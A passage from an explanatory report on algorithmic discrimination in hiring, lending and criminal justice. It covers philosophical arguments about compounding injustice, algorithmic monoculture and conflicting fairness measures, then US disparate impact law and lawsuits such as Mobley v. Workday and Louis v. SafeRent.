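### Adding to an old wrong

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that acting on data shaped by past injustice can add to that injustice even when the data is accurate. She imagines Aliyah, who went to an unjustly underfunded school and lacks the skills employers want, and whose record has no errors to correct.

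An employer that rejects Aliyah for her poor skills bases its decision on a direct effect of the injustice and makes the harm worse, because she now lacks the job as well as the education. Hellman calls this compounding the injustice. The employer bears some responsibility for the added harm, though less than the state that underfunded the school, so it has a moral reason not to reject her. Other reasons can outweigh this one, including the employer's need for people who can do the work. Hellman accepts that her principle may help only applicants who fall just short of their rivals.

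Switching to different data may not help. In another of her examples, Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. A lender knows that judging people by income disadvantages Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and settles on credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination has probably affected all three, and the lender still rejects Darnell when it uses the new model.

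In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Benjamin Eidelson objects that most employers and lenders don't base their decisions on the past wrong. Suppose a state denies a prisoner early release because a personality test shows a tendency to violence. The prisoner would have passed if nobody had abused him as a child, but the state would care about violent tendencies even in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson doesn't see it as complicit in the abuse. He is more sympathetic to Hellman's example of an insurer that charges a woman more because her partner beat her, since the insurer seems to treat the abuse as acceptable. Hellman replied that acting on the effects of a wrong is enough, and that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

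Eidelson's own objection concerns consequences. Where jobs and status are divided along racial lines, employers expect less of the disadvantaged group, so its members have less reason to invest in skills, which confirms the expectation. Accurately selecting the best candidates sustains this pattern. Relying on predictions makes it worse, because future top performers from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other top performers and so look less promising.

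Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* summarises another alternative, from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. He proposes a duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse off, which he thinks explains Hellman's examples better.

On Hellman's account, an employer needs to find out why Aliyah's skills are poor. It can usually only guess, although Hellman thinks the best available evidence is enough. On Eidelson's account, the employer needs to find out who gets the jobs overall, which it can check in its own log. Eidelson's account also covers height requirements that exclude women, even though no earlier injustice explains the difference in height. But it gives Aliyah a weaker complaint, and it sometimes favours the stricter rule. If easier loans would lead many borrowers to default and leave them worse off, Eidelson would keep the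 original lending criteria despite the racial gap they produce.

### Rejected everywhere

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a bank whose training data happens to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. The model learns to reject applicants named Jamila, including one who would have repaid. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that such an arbitrary refusal does not in itself wrong her, because a bank owes applicants no duty to pursue its own profits efficiently.

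One ethical objection applies when every lender uses the same model, or different models trained on the same flawed data. An applicant rejected because of a chance pattern in that data then cannot borrow from anyone. On this view, shutting someone out of all lending needs a justification, and a chance pattern does not provide one. This can happen even if the models pass every test for bias between groups.

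Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject about one good applicant in ten million, but if they share a model, they will all reject the same one in five. The average good applicant gets two wrong rejections either way, so an audit of any single employer would miss the difference. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this pattern outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022).

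Employers can lose out too. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that two firms sharing an algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the firms' separate judgements. For example, a shared model might rank an outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 10% of the time and lower otherwise. Two firms that each hire one person from this ranking will miss her 30% of the time. Two independent recruiters who each rank her first only half the time will both miss her at most 25% of the time, because the second can correct the first one's mistake.

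*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) presents the best objection to the argument from exclusion. An applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because a firm that loses its preferred candidates to rivals has to go further down its list. The number of people without work may also be the same however employers choose, since 20 people will miss out if 120 apply for 100 jobs.

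Other models of the hiring market also give fairly little reason to worry about total welfare. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to total welfare in the market it studies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly when firms use a shared score strategically instead of all interviewing the same top scorers.

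However, Creel and Hellman's complaint is about individuals, and the same people can lose every time even if total welfare does not fall. The 20 who miss out this year may do better next year if employers vary in how they choose, but will probably be mostly the same 20 if all employers use one model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* itself concludes that, on informational grounds, several algorithms are better than one, provided the one is no better than each of the others.

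How often this happens is less clear. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which uses data from the vendor pymetrics, found that few applicants encountered the same model at different employers. Employers can therefore share a vendor without sharing a model, though according to the study, relying on the same vendor can still link their decisions.

Creel and Hellman propose varying the models employers use. If several models are about equally accurate, an employer can pick one at random for each applicant, so that a single model's mistakes don't count against an applicant at every employer. This only helps if the models make different mistakes.

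### Who is to blame

Harm that nobody intended can seem to be nobody's fault, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. The managers who made the original decisions did not know that a model would learn from them. The developer did not choose the pattern the model found, and the employer cannot see how the product it bought works. The software has no moral duties, so blaming it makes little sense.

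But people can be to blame for carelessness as well as for intended harm. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in 2019) points out that designers can innocently overlook bias in their data and so reproduce past prejudice. Overlooking bias was easier to excuse in 2014, when Amazon began building its recruiting tool, than it is today. A developer that now trains a model on managers' decisions without comparing the results for men and women is ignoring a well-known risk. As Hellman notes, the employer also chooses which criteria to use and how much weight to give them.

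The developer and the deployer of a system share a duty to foresee harm because each has information the other lacks. The developer knows what the model predicts and which groups were scarce in the training data. The deployer knows who applied, what cut-off score it set and who was rejected. Neither can excuse itself by saying that the other should have checked, though a deployer is less to blame if the developer misled it and more to blame if it never asked.

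Blame also depends on what people knew at the time. British police chiefs, for example, already knew about the racial bias when they lowered the face-matching threshold again in 2024.

Uniform exclusion leaves a more serious gap. If ten employers each make a defensible decision to buy the same model, no single employer has shut anyone out of the whole market, and none can see that the other nine rejected the same person. Only the vendor or a regulator with data from many employers could notice the pattern. Katyal wants companies to adopt codes of conduct, write impact statements and protect whistleblowers, partly because trade secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing such problems. Impact statements could help if vendors had to check whether their clients were rejecting the same people, but a vendor has little reason to publish what it finds.

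### Why fairness measures conflict

A company that accepts a duty to check for unfairness must decide what to measure. The identity given earlier explains why ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS could both be right:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For COMPAS, p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend. PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

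Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| Labelled high-risk but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

In group A, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 30%. In group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.43, which gives 13%. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool labels more of its members high-risk and makes more mistakes, and those mistakes fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend. The same arithmetic applies to a human parole board. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 13% without missing more reoffenders, about 84% of its high-risk labels would have to be correct.

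Both sides can claim to treat like cases alike, one by comparing people who got the same label and the other by comparing people who later behaved the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, using an example of people assigned to different rooms. Lily Hu replies that unless a tool is perfectly accurate, its scores cannot mean the same thing for every group a person belongs to. Hellman takes an intermediate view. If the balance between false positives and false negatives differs between groups, she treats this as a sign of possible unfairness but not as proof, because base rates also affect the balance.

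A high false positive rate is a serious grievance if the label leads to prison, but much less of one if it leads to an offer of help. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, traces the apparent impossibility of fairness to the habit of judging decision procedures in isolation. A court could make the conflict between fairness measures less harmful, though not remove it, by changing what happens to people labelled high-risk.

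### When the base rates are wrong

All these measures become unreliable if the base rates come from biased records. Suppose the table counts rearrests, and 200 of group A's 500 rearrests were for conduct that police ignore in group B. With equal policing, the base rate would be 30% in both groups. Suppose also that the tool labelled 70% of those 200 people high-risk, the same share as for everyone else who was rearrested.

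By group B's standard, only 210 of the 500 people labelled high-risk in group A reoffended. Group A's true PPV is therefore 42%, compared with 70% in group B, and its true false positive rate is 41% (290 of 700), compared with 13%. A developer relying on the records would see equal PPVs and conclude that the label meant the same thing in both groups. The recorded false positive rates would still differ between the groups, but by less than the true rates do.

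Comparing selection rates, the simplest measure, would be the most informative in this case. The tool labels 50% of group A and 30% of group B high-risk although both groups behave alike, so policing accounts for the whole difference. Equal selection rates are a sensible target if the true base rates are equal. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. This lack of evidence is a reason to distrust the recorded gap, but it does not establish that the true rates are the same.

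Choosing a measure therefore requires outside evidence about the records. If none exists, a developer can at least predict something less affected by police discretion, such as arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests. If the base rates are accurate but result from past injustice, better records will not settle the choice, which then depends on arguments like Hellman's and Eidelson's.

### Compared with human decisions

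The objections so far would carry less weight if human decisions were worse. Eidelson cites a 2018 paper in which Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can protect people from the explicit and implicit biases of human decision-makers, and that algorithmic decisions may be easier to investigate.

This argument is strong because researchers can give a model the same CV under different names thousands of times, while a manager would remember having seen it. Sunstein also reports that algorithms are better than judges at predicting which defendants will flee, partly because judges give too much weight to the current charge. Human discretion can even reintroduce bias. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

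A model can also be easier to correct than human judgement. For example, Ziad Obermeyer's team and the developer removed most of the health-care algorithm's measured bias by changing the label it predicted. A training course seems unlikely to change thousands of doctors' judgements as much.

The argument holds in a particular case only if someone has access to the model and to outcomes that its label does not distort. Obermeyer's team had both, whereas outsiders still cannot examine the exact COMPAS model. The organisation must also be willing to fix what it finds, and the correction must last, which it did not in Amsterdam. Staff who use the corrected model must not reintroduce the bias. Finally, the model must be fairer than the particular people it replaces. An organisation can know this only if it has tested those people too, as Amsterdam tested its caseworkers.

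A single model could replace many different human biases with one that affects everybody. Giving auditors access to the model also does little for the person who was rejected. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know how a decision was reached so that they can correct errors and plan what to do next. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials could not have explained a parent's risk score, because they never saw the reasons for it.

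The case for algorithms is therefore strong only where independent people test a system and can force changes to it, because being able to inspect a model does little good if nobody inspects it.

### Is it unfair to correct for group membership?

Suppose an employer finds that its hiring tool disadvantages group B, so it sets a cut-off of 60 for group A and 55 for group B. An applicant from group A who scored 58 may reasonably ask why someone from group B who scored 56 got an interview.

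If the tool learned from managers who underrated group B by five points, the employer has a good reason to use different cut-offs. The group B applicant who scored 56 would have scored 61 under fair ratings and is the better candidate. A single cut-off would treat applicants with the same score as equally able when they are not.

If the scores are accurate, the employer needs a different justification. It could argue that rejecting people from group B would compound an injustice or sustain a harmful social pattern. It could also follow Robert Long, who argues that thresholds should differ when mistakes harm one group more than another. These are serious reasons, but acting on them puts the applicant from group A at a disadvantage because of something he probably did not cause. The reasons are more persuasive when the difference in scores is small and the harm to group B is large.

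Kleinberg and colleagues argue in a separate 2018 paper that someone who cares about the mix of people selected should keep the most accurate predictions and adjust the thresholds for each group. Anyone who knows the thresholds can then see how much weight the employer gives to group membership. However, this means openly applying different rules to different groups, which the law may forbid.

Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models is easier to defend, because every applicant then faces the same rule. Some applicants will be rejected whom the other model would have selected. But if Creel and Hellman are right that an isolated arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody, those applicants have no claim to be judged by the other model. If every less discriminatory model is also less accurate, the employer must decide how much accuracy to give up and be ready to defend that choice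 to the people it rejects.

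## Discrimination claims in United States courts

If groups A and B in that example were racial groups, an American employer that used the two cut-offs would probably break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a hiring tool's score would probably count as a test. But an employer can also lose a case over a single cut-off for everyone, because Title VII covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment.

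### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Suppose a retailer uses a screening tool that learned from its managers' past decisions, and the tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women. A woman it rejected can sue without showing that anyone meant to discriminate.

The claimant must first identify a specific employment practice and show that it caused the disparity. She does not have to identify which of the model's thousands of inputs was responsible, because Title VII lets a claimant treat a process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The employer cannot defend itself by showing that it hired equal numbers of men and women. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair final result does not excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier stage.

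The retailer then has to prove that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Accuracy at predicting managers' decisions is weak proof, because the managers may have been wrong. The Supreme Court rejected similar evidence in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), where a company had defended its tests by comparing the scores with supervisors' rankings of workers. One reason was that nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. A lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2025) says that any AI that ranks or recommends applicants is a selection tool that the employer must validate, but that most are too opaque for the required testing.

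Even if the retailer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the retailer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served its needs. The search among equally accurate models described earlier could find one. It is less clear whether a model the claimant's expert builds during the lawsuit would count, since the retailer had no earlier chance to refuse it.

A disparate treatment claim requires proof of intent, so it usually doesn't cover a bias that a model learned without anyone noticing. A developer who deliberately gave a hiring model the applicant's sex as an input could face such a claim, even with no ill will toward women.

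Four other federal laws cover age, disability, housing and credit, and claims under them work differently.

| Law | Main differences from a Title VII impact claim |
|---|---|
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (workers aged 40 and over) | The employer need only prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Courts disagree on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring impact claims. |
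| Americans with Disabilities Act | A claimant can challenge a criterion that screened out one disabled person, without group statistics. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations. |
| Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court accepted impact claims in 2015 but demanded a robust causal link between the policy and the disparity. |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. Lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, or tell them that they can ask for them. |

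Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The Justice Department now reads Title VII more narrowly, but private claimants can still sue.

### Statistics, records and access to the model

A claimant needs enough applicants to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap in selection rates. Courts often look for a gap of at least two or three standard deviations. Suppose a tool advances 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.8. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is about three standard deviations. With 100 in each, it is less than one, so a claimant could lose a case against a small employer that used the same tool.

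When a vendor's tool screens applicants for many customers, even a small gap between groups can be statistically significant. If a tool advanced 30% of a million younger applicants and 29.5% of a million older ones, the gap would be more than seven standard deviations, even though the impact ratio would be 0.98. Courts disagree on whether a claimant must also show that a gap matters in practice.

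To calculate any of this, the claimant needs a log of each applicant's demographic group, score and outcome, as well as the cut-off score and the version of the tool. The claimant usually has only a rejection email and must get the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to give the other evidence. An employer needs the same log for its defence, plus a study linking scores to job performance.

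Anyone with access to the model can also run matched tests like those described earlier. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) recommends running them on an employer's past applications and on simulated ones. These tests would miss a neutral criterion that burdens one group, such as a penalty for employment gaps, if both applications in a pair had the same gap. Comparing the groups' selection rates among real applicants would show the criterion's effect.

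### Does amplification matter legally?

The first step of a disparate impact claim compares outcomes between groups of applicants, so a claimant does not have to show that a model is more biased than its training data. A tool that copies a 20-point gap from its data is as open to challenge as one that creates the gap.

Amplification can still affect who is responsible and for how much. In the earlier example, managers hired 50% of men and 40% of women, while the model selected 50% and 25%. The vendor might argue that its customer's managers caused the disparity. But if this year's applicants are similar to those the managers considered, the managers' pattern accounts for only 10 points of the gap. The model added the other 15, or 150 extra rejections for every 1,000 women. A claimant who can show this has a better argument that the software caused additional harm. A model of similar accuracy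 that did not widen the gap would also be a strong candidate for the less discriminatory alternative.

However, few claimants will go to the trouble of obtaining the training data to prove amplification, because the disparity alone is enough for the first step.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case concerns Workday, which sells human resources software. Employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting system in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

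Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and been rejected each time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing at the same company as a contractor. His CV showed that he had graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which could have revealed his race, sex and approximate age.

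Mobley alleged that Workday's tools relied on biased training data and reflected employers' own biases. According to his complaint, one tool learned only from a company's existing employees, and could detect that an employer disfavoured a protected group and then recommend its members less often, which would reinforce bias in the sense used here. Workday denies this, and told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Even if true, this would not answer a claim of disparate impact, because a tool can disadvantage a protected group by using other data that act as proxies for those characteristics.

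#### The vendor as a legal agent

Federal employment law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because it did not plausibly show that Workday helped to procure employees (Law and the Workplace, 2024), but she let Mobley amend it.

She ruled on the amended complaint in July 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She again rejected the employment agency theory, this time for good, because an agency finds candidates for employers, while Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied.

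The judge accepted a different theory, that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its tools. The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, meaning someone who acts on its behalf. A company can therefore be liable itself if employers delegate a traditional task to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. A spreadsheet vendor would not be liable if an employer sorted applicants by birth date and dropped everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet does not help choose candidates. Workday's tools allegedly did, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

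Lin had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer conceded that an intentional discrimination claim against the employer would require the employer to know. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be sued either, nobody would be liable.

Judge Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but Lin ruled that under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Mobley may try to revive the dismissed claims if discovery produces evidence of intent.

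At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, and Lin ruled only that they were plausible. Mobley's run of rejections supports that finding but is poor evidence of a disparity. Workday's figures for 2024 imply about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, roughly one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. With millions of people applying, many would have Mobley's experience without any discrimination.

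The law firm Seyfarth also doubts that most employers would say they delegate rejections to the software. If discovery shows that employers do not delegate these decisions, the legal-agent theory could still fail on the facts.

#### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and did not get a recommendation from its AI. The AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and either passed the result to the employer or automatically rejected the applicant. A "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares a CV with a job advert, could be enough.

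Workday objected that employers switch its features on or off and that the effects would vary between them. Lin answered that the central issue, whether the system disadvantages older applicants overall, is the same for everyone in the group. She deferred the question of how much any disparity came from employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms. She also held that applicants who want the practice stopped need not show they would have got the job, since their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still matter to any damages award.

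The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine believes this was the first such certification over AI hiring tools, but notes that the legal standard at this stage is low. The certification mainly let Mobley notify other applicants.

Workday said that it had not rejected anyone itself, but that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. It also wanted to exclude people assessed by HiredScore, another of its products. According to People Matters, Workday called HiredScore a separate product on separate technology, but the court ordered it to identify the customers that had used HiredScore features too.

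#### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Lin dismissed the claims under California law and one applicant's claim of physical disability discrimination, but allowed the plaintiffs to file a new complaint. The lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiffs filed their new complaint three weeks later (HR Dive, 2026).

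Most of the case against Workday survived. On 22 June, Judge Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants in other states seeking jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that Workday can be directly liable under that law as an employer's legal agent, even if the employer itself is not.

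Lin also let a cancer survivor with asthma argue that the software could infer disability from proxies such as employment gaps and medical leave. Workday had challenged only the plaintiff's right to add this theory, so the ruling does not endorse the theory itself. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July a judge refused to let Workday appeal early on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims based on age. An appeals court could still end the age claim after years of litigation.

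Workday has said publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that on 29 May a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it, which made it legally privileged. The ruling lets a company investigate its own product without handing the results to its opponents, but it also leaves outsiders unable to check Workday's claim. Workday would probably have to disclose the tests if it relied on them in its defence.

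#### Where the case stands

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.
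- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery does not record it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The second argument is the most serious, because the age claim depends on comparing older applicants with younger ones. Lin had earlier suggested using graduation dates as a proxy for age to find members of the collective, and an expert might be able to use them for the comparison too. The third argument is weaker than it looks, because most applications fail whether or not an employer uses AI, and most people who join such a lawsuit were turned down. A better test would compare the success of older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after those employers switched the feature on.

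Workday and the plaintiffs can each find support in the Supreme Court's decision in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class, because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion. Workday similarly argues that each employer's recruiters make the decisions. But the Court indicated that applicants could sue together over a biased test that an employer gave to all of them, which is closer to how the plaintiffs describe Workday's AI.

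Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### Eightfold and the right to see a report

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in California under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and its Californian counterpart. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, scores them from 0 to 5 on their likely success in a job and sends the score to employers without the applicants' knowledge. Because *Kistler v. Eightfold* is not a discrimination case, the plaintiffs do not need statistics about groups.

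The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports on a person's character and reputation, as well as their credit, if a company supplies them for employment decisions. An employer must tell applicants that it will obtain such a report and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The company that compiled the report must investigate any information the applicant disputes.

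Whether a hiring score is such a report depends largely on where the information comes from and what Eightfold does with it. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates choose to share or its customers provide. If the scores do qualify, employers would owe applicants the notices.

A wilful violator owes each person $100 to $1,000 even without proof of financial loss, so a class of one million people could claim at least $100 million. But the remedy addresses secrecy more than bias. An applicant who sees a low score can correct a wrong job title, but cannot tell from one report whether the model gives lower scores to a whole group.

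### Tenants and homeowners

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. A landlord's agent turned her down because of her score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, which began in 2022, she and other plaintiffs alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the court let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed.

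In November 2024 a judge approved a $2.275 million settlement, with about $1.175 million for applicants and $1.1 million for their lawyers. For five years SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants who use vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated it. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The alleged fault was mainly in the score's design, which left out the subsidy, so more representative training data would not have fixed it.

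In *Huskey v. State Farm*, also filed in 2022, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, alleges that State Farm's fraud-detection software subjects Black customers' insurance claims to more checks and longer delays. Her lawyers had no access to the software, so they relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black homeowners were 39% more likely to report having to send extra paperwork.

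In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed part of the case against State Farm but let a Fair Housing Act claim proceed. The survey helped make that claim plausible, but it cannot show that software caused the difference, since human claims handlers might also demand more paperwork. State Farm's records could show which insurance claims the software flagged and what happened to them next.

### iTutorGroup and the two birth dates

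The best-known American settlement over automated hiring did not involve learned bias. According to the EEOC's 2022 complaint, iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this when the company offered her an interview after she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details.

That pair of applications is strong evidence of disparate treatment, since only the date had changed. A learned bias is harder to expose this way because it may depend on work history, wording and many other details that differ between real applicants.

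iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay a total of $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants. It also agreed to adopt anti-discrimination policies, train staff and invite those applicants to reapply if it resumed hiring in the United States. The case is often cited as the EEOC's first settlement over AI discrimination, although a simple age filter does not require AI.

### What the deployer and the developer may have to pay

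In a successful impact claim under Title VII, a court can order an employer to stop using a tool, hire people who were wrongly rejected and pay the wages they lost. It cannot award damages for distress or to punish the employer. Those require proof of intent, and the law caps them at $50,000 to $300,000 per claimant, depending on the employer's size. California's discrimination law has no such cap, which is one reason Lin's June ruling matters to Workday. Under the federal age discrimination law, a court can double lost wages if the violation was wilful.

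The number of jobs limits the total compensation for lost wages. Suppose a biased tool wrongly rejected 500 people, but a fair one would have led to only 20 more hires from their group, each of whom would have earned $10,000 a year more than they did elsewhere. The group's lost wages would then total about $200,000 a year, however many people share the compensation.

An injunction may cost a developer more than damages, because it can affect a product that every customer uses. A losing defendant also usually pays the claimants' lawyers as well as its own. In the SafeRent settlement, the claimants' lawyers received nearly half the money. Workday has defended *Mobley* for more than three years without reaching a trial.

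Lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers to check their contracts with vendors for audit rights and indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's losses. An indemnity does not prevent applicants from suing the employer, and it helps only to the extent that the vendor can pay. The employer may have few other ways to recover its losses, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that Title VII gives a liable employer no right to recover a share from others who contributed to the violation. Courts may also refuse to enforce some indemnities. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer pass all its liability for inaccessible flats on to the architect, because that would have weakened the developer's incentive to obey the law. Audit rights are probably more useful, because they let an employer find a disparity before applicants do.

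The legal-agent theory adds a defendant without releasing the employer from liability. Its reach is uncertain because it rests largely on one trial judge's pretrial rulings, which other judges need not follow. Where courts reject it, applicants would have to sue employers one by one, with less data in each case.

Employers therefore gain little by saying that the vendor's software made the decision. Lin cited a 1978 Supreme Court warning that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by handing a discriminatory programme to another company. Impact claims do not depend on what the employer knew or intended, and the employer bought the tool, switched it on and acted on the scores. An employer that blames the software also helps the claimant with the first step by identifying the practice that caused the rejection.

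## United States agencies and state laws

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, so private lawsuits are now the main way to challenge a biased hiring tool under federal law. Meanwhile, several states have applied their own discrimination laws to AI. If a tool selects far fewer women than men without anyone intending it, an employer that uses it nationwide is unlikely to face a federal investigation but could face a state investigation in New Jersey.

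### The April 2025 order

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by the National Association of Realtors). The order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. It also revoked presidential approval of Justice Department regulations on disparate impact, according to Holland & Knight's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). Those regulations covered organisations that receive federal money, and the department rescinded them in December 2025. The EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

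The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that a law meant to stop people from making decisions based on race ends up encouraging them to do so. On this view, an employer that can be held liable for unequal results has a reason to monitor the racial make-up of those results and adjust its decisions to change it.

Civil rights groups reply that the order misreads the law, as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues in *Trump's Executive Order: Fundamentally Misunderstanding the Law*. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the campaign group Free Press argues that most AI models are not designed to discriminate, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination would miss most of the bias they learn.

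Disparate impact law also does not require equal results, since an employer can defend unequal ones by proving that its tool is job-related. The administration's worry is most convincing when that proof is expensive or uncertain, because an employer may then find it cheaper to change the results than to defend them.

### Three narrower requirements

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives the fullest version of the administration's argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, written for the EEOC and dated 9 June 2026. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence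 that it would have lost such a claim.

The Office reasons that the government may not push employers into racial decisions that the Constitution forbids the government to make itself. It would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way of exposing hidden intent. It calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability whether or not the employer probably meant to discriminate, and it sets out three requirements for any claim:

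- The employer's justification need only be rational or helpful to a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures count as job-related unless they are arbitrary.
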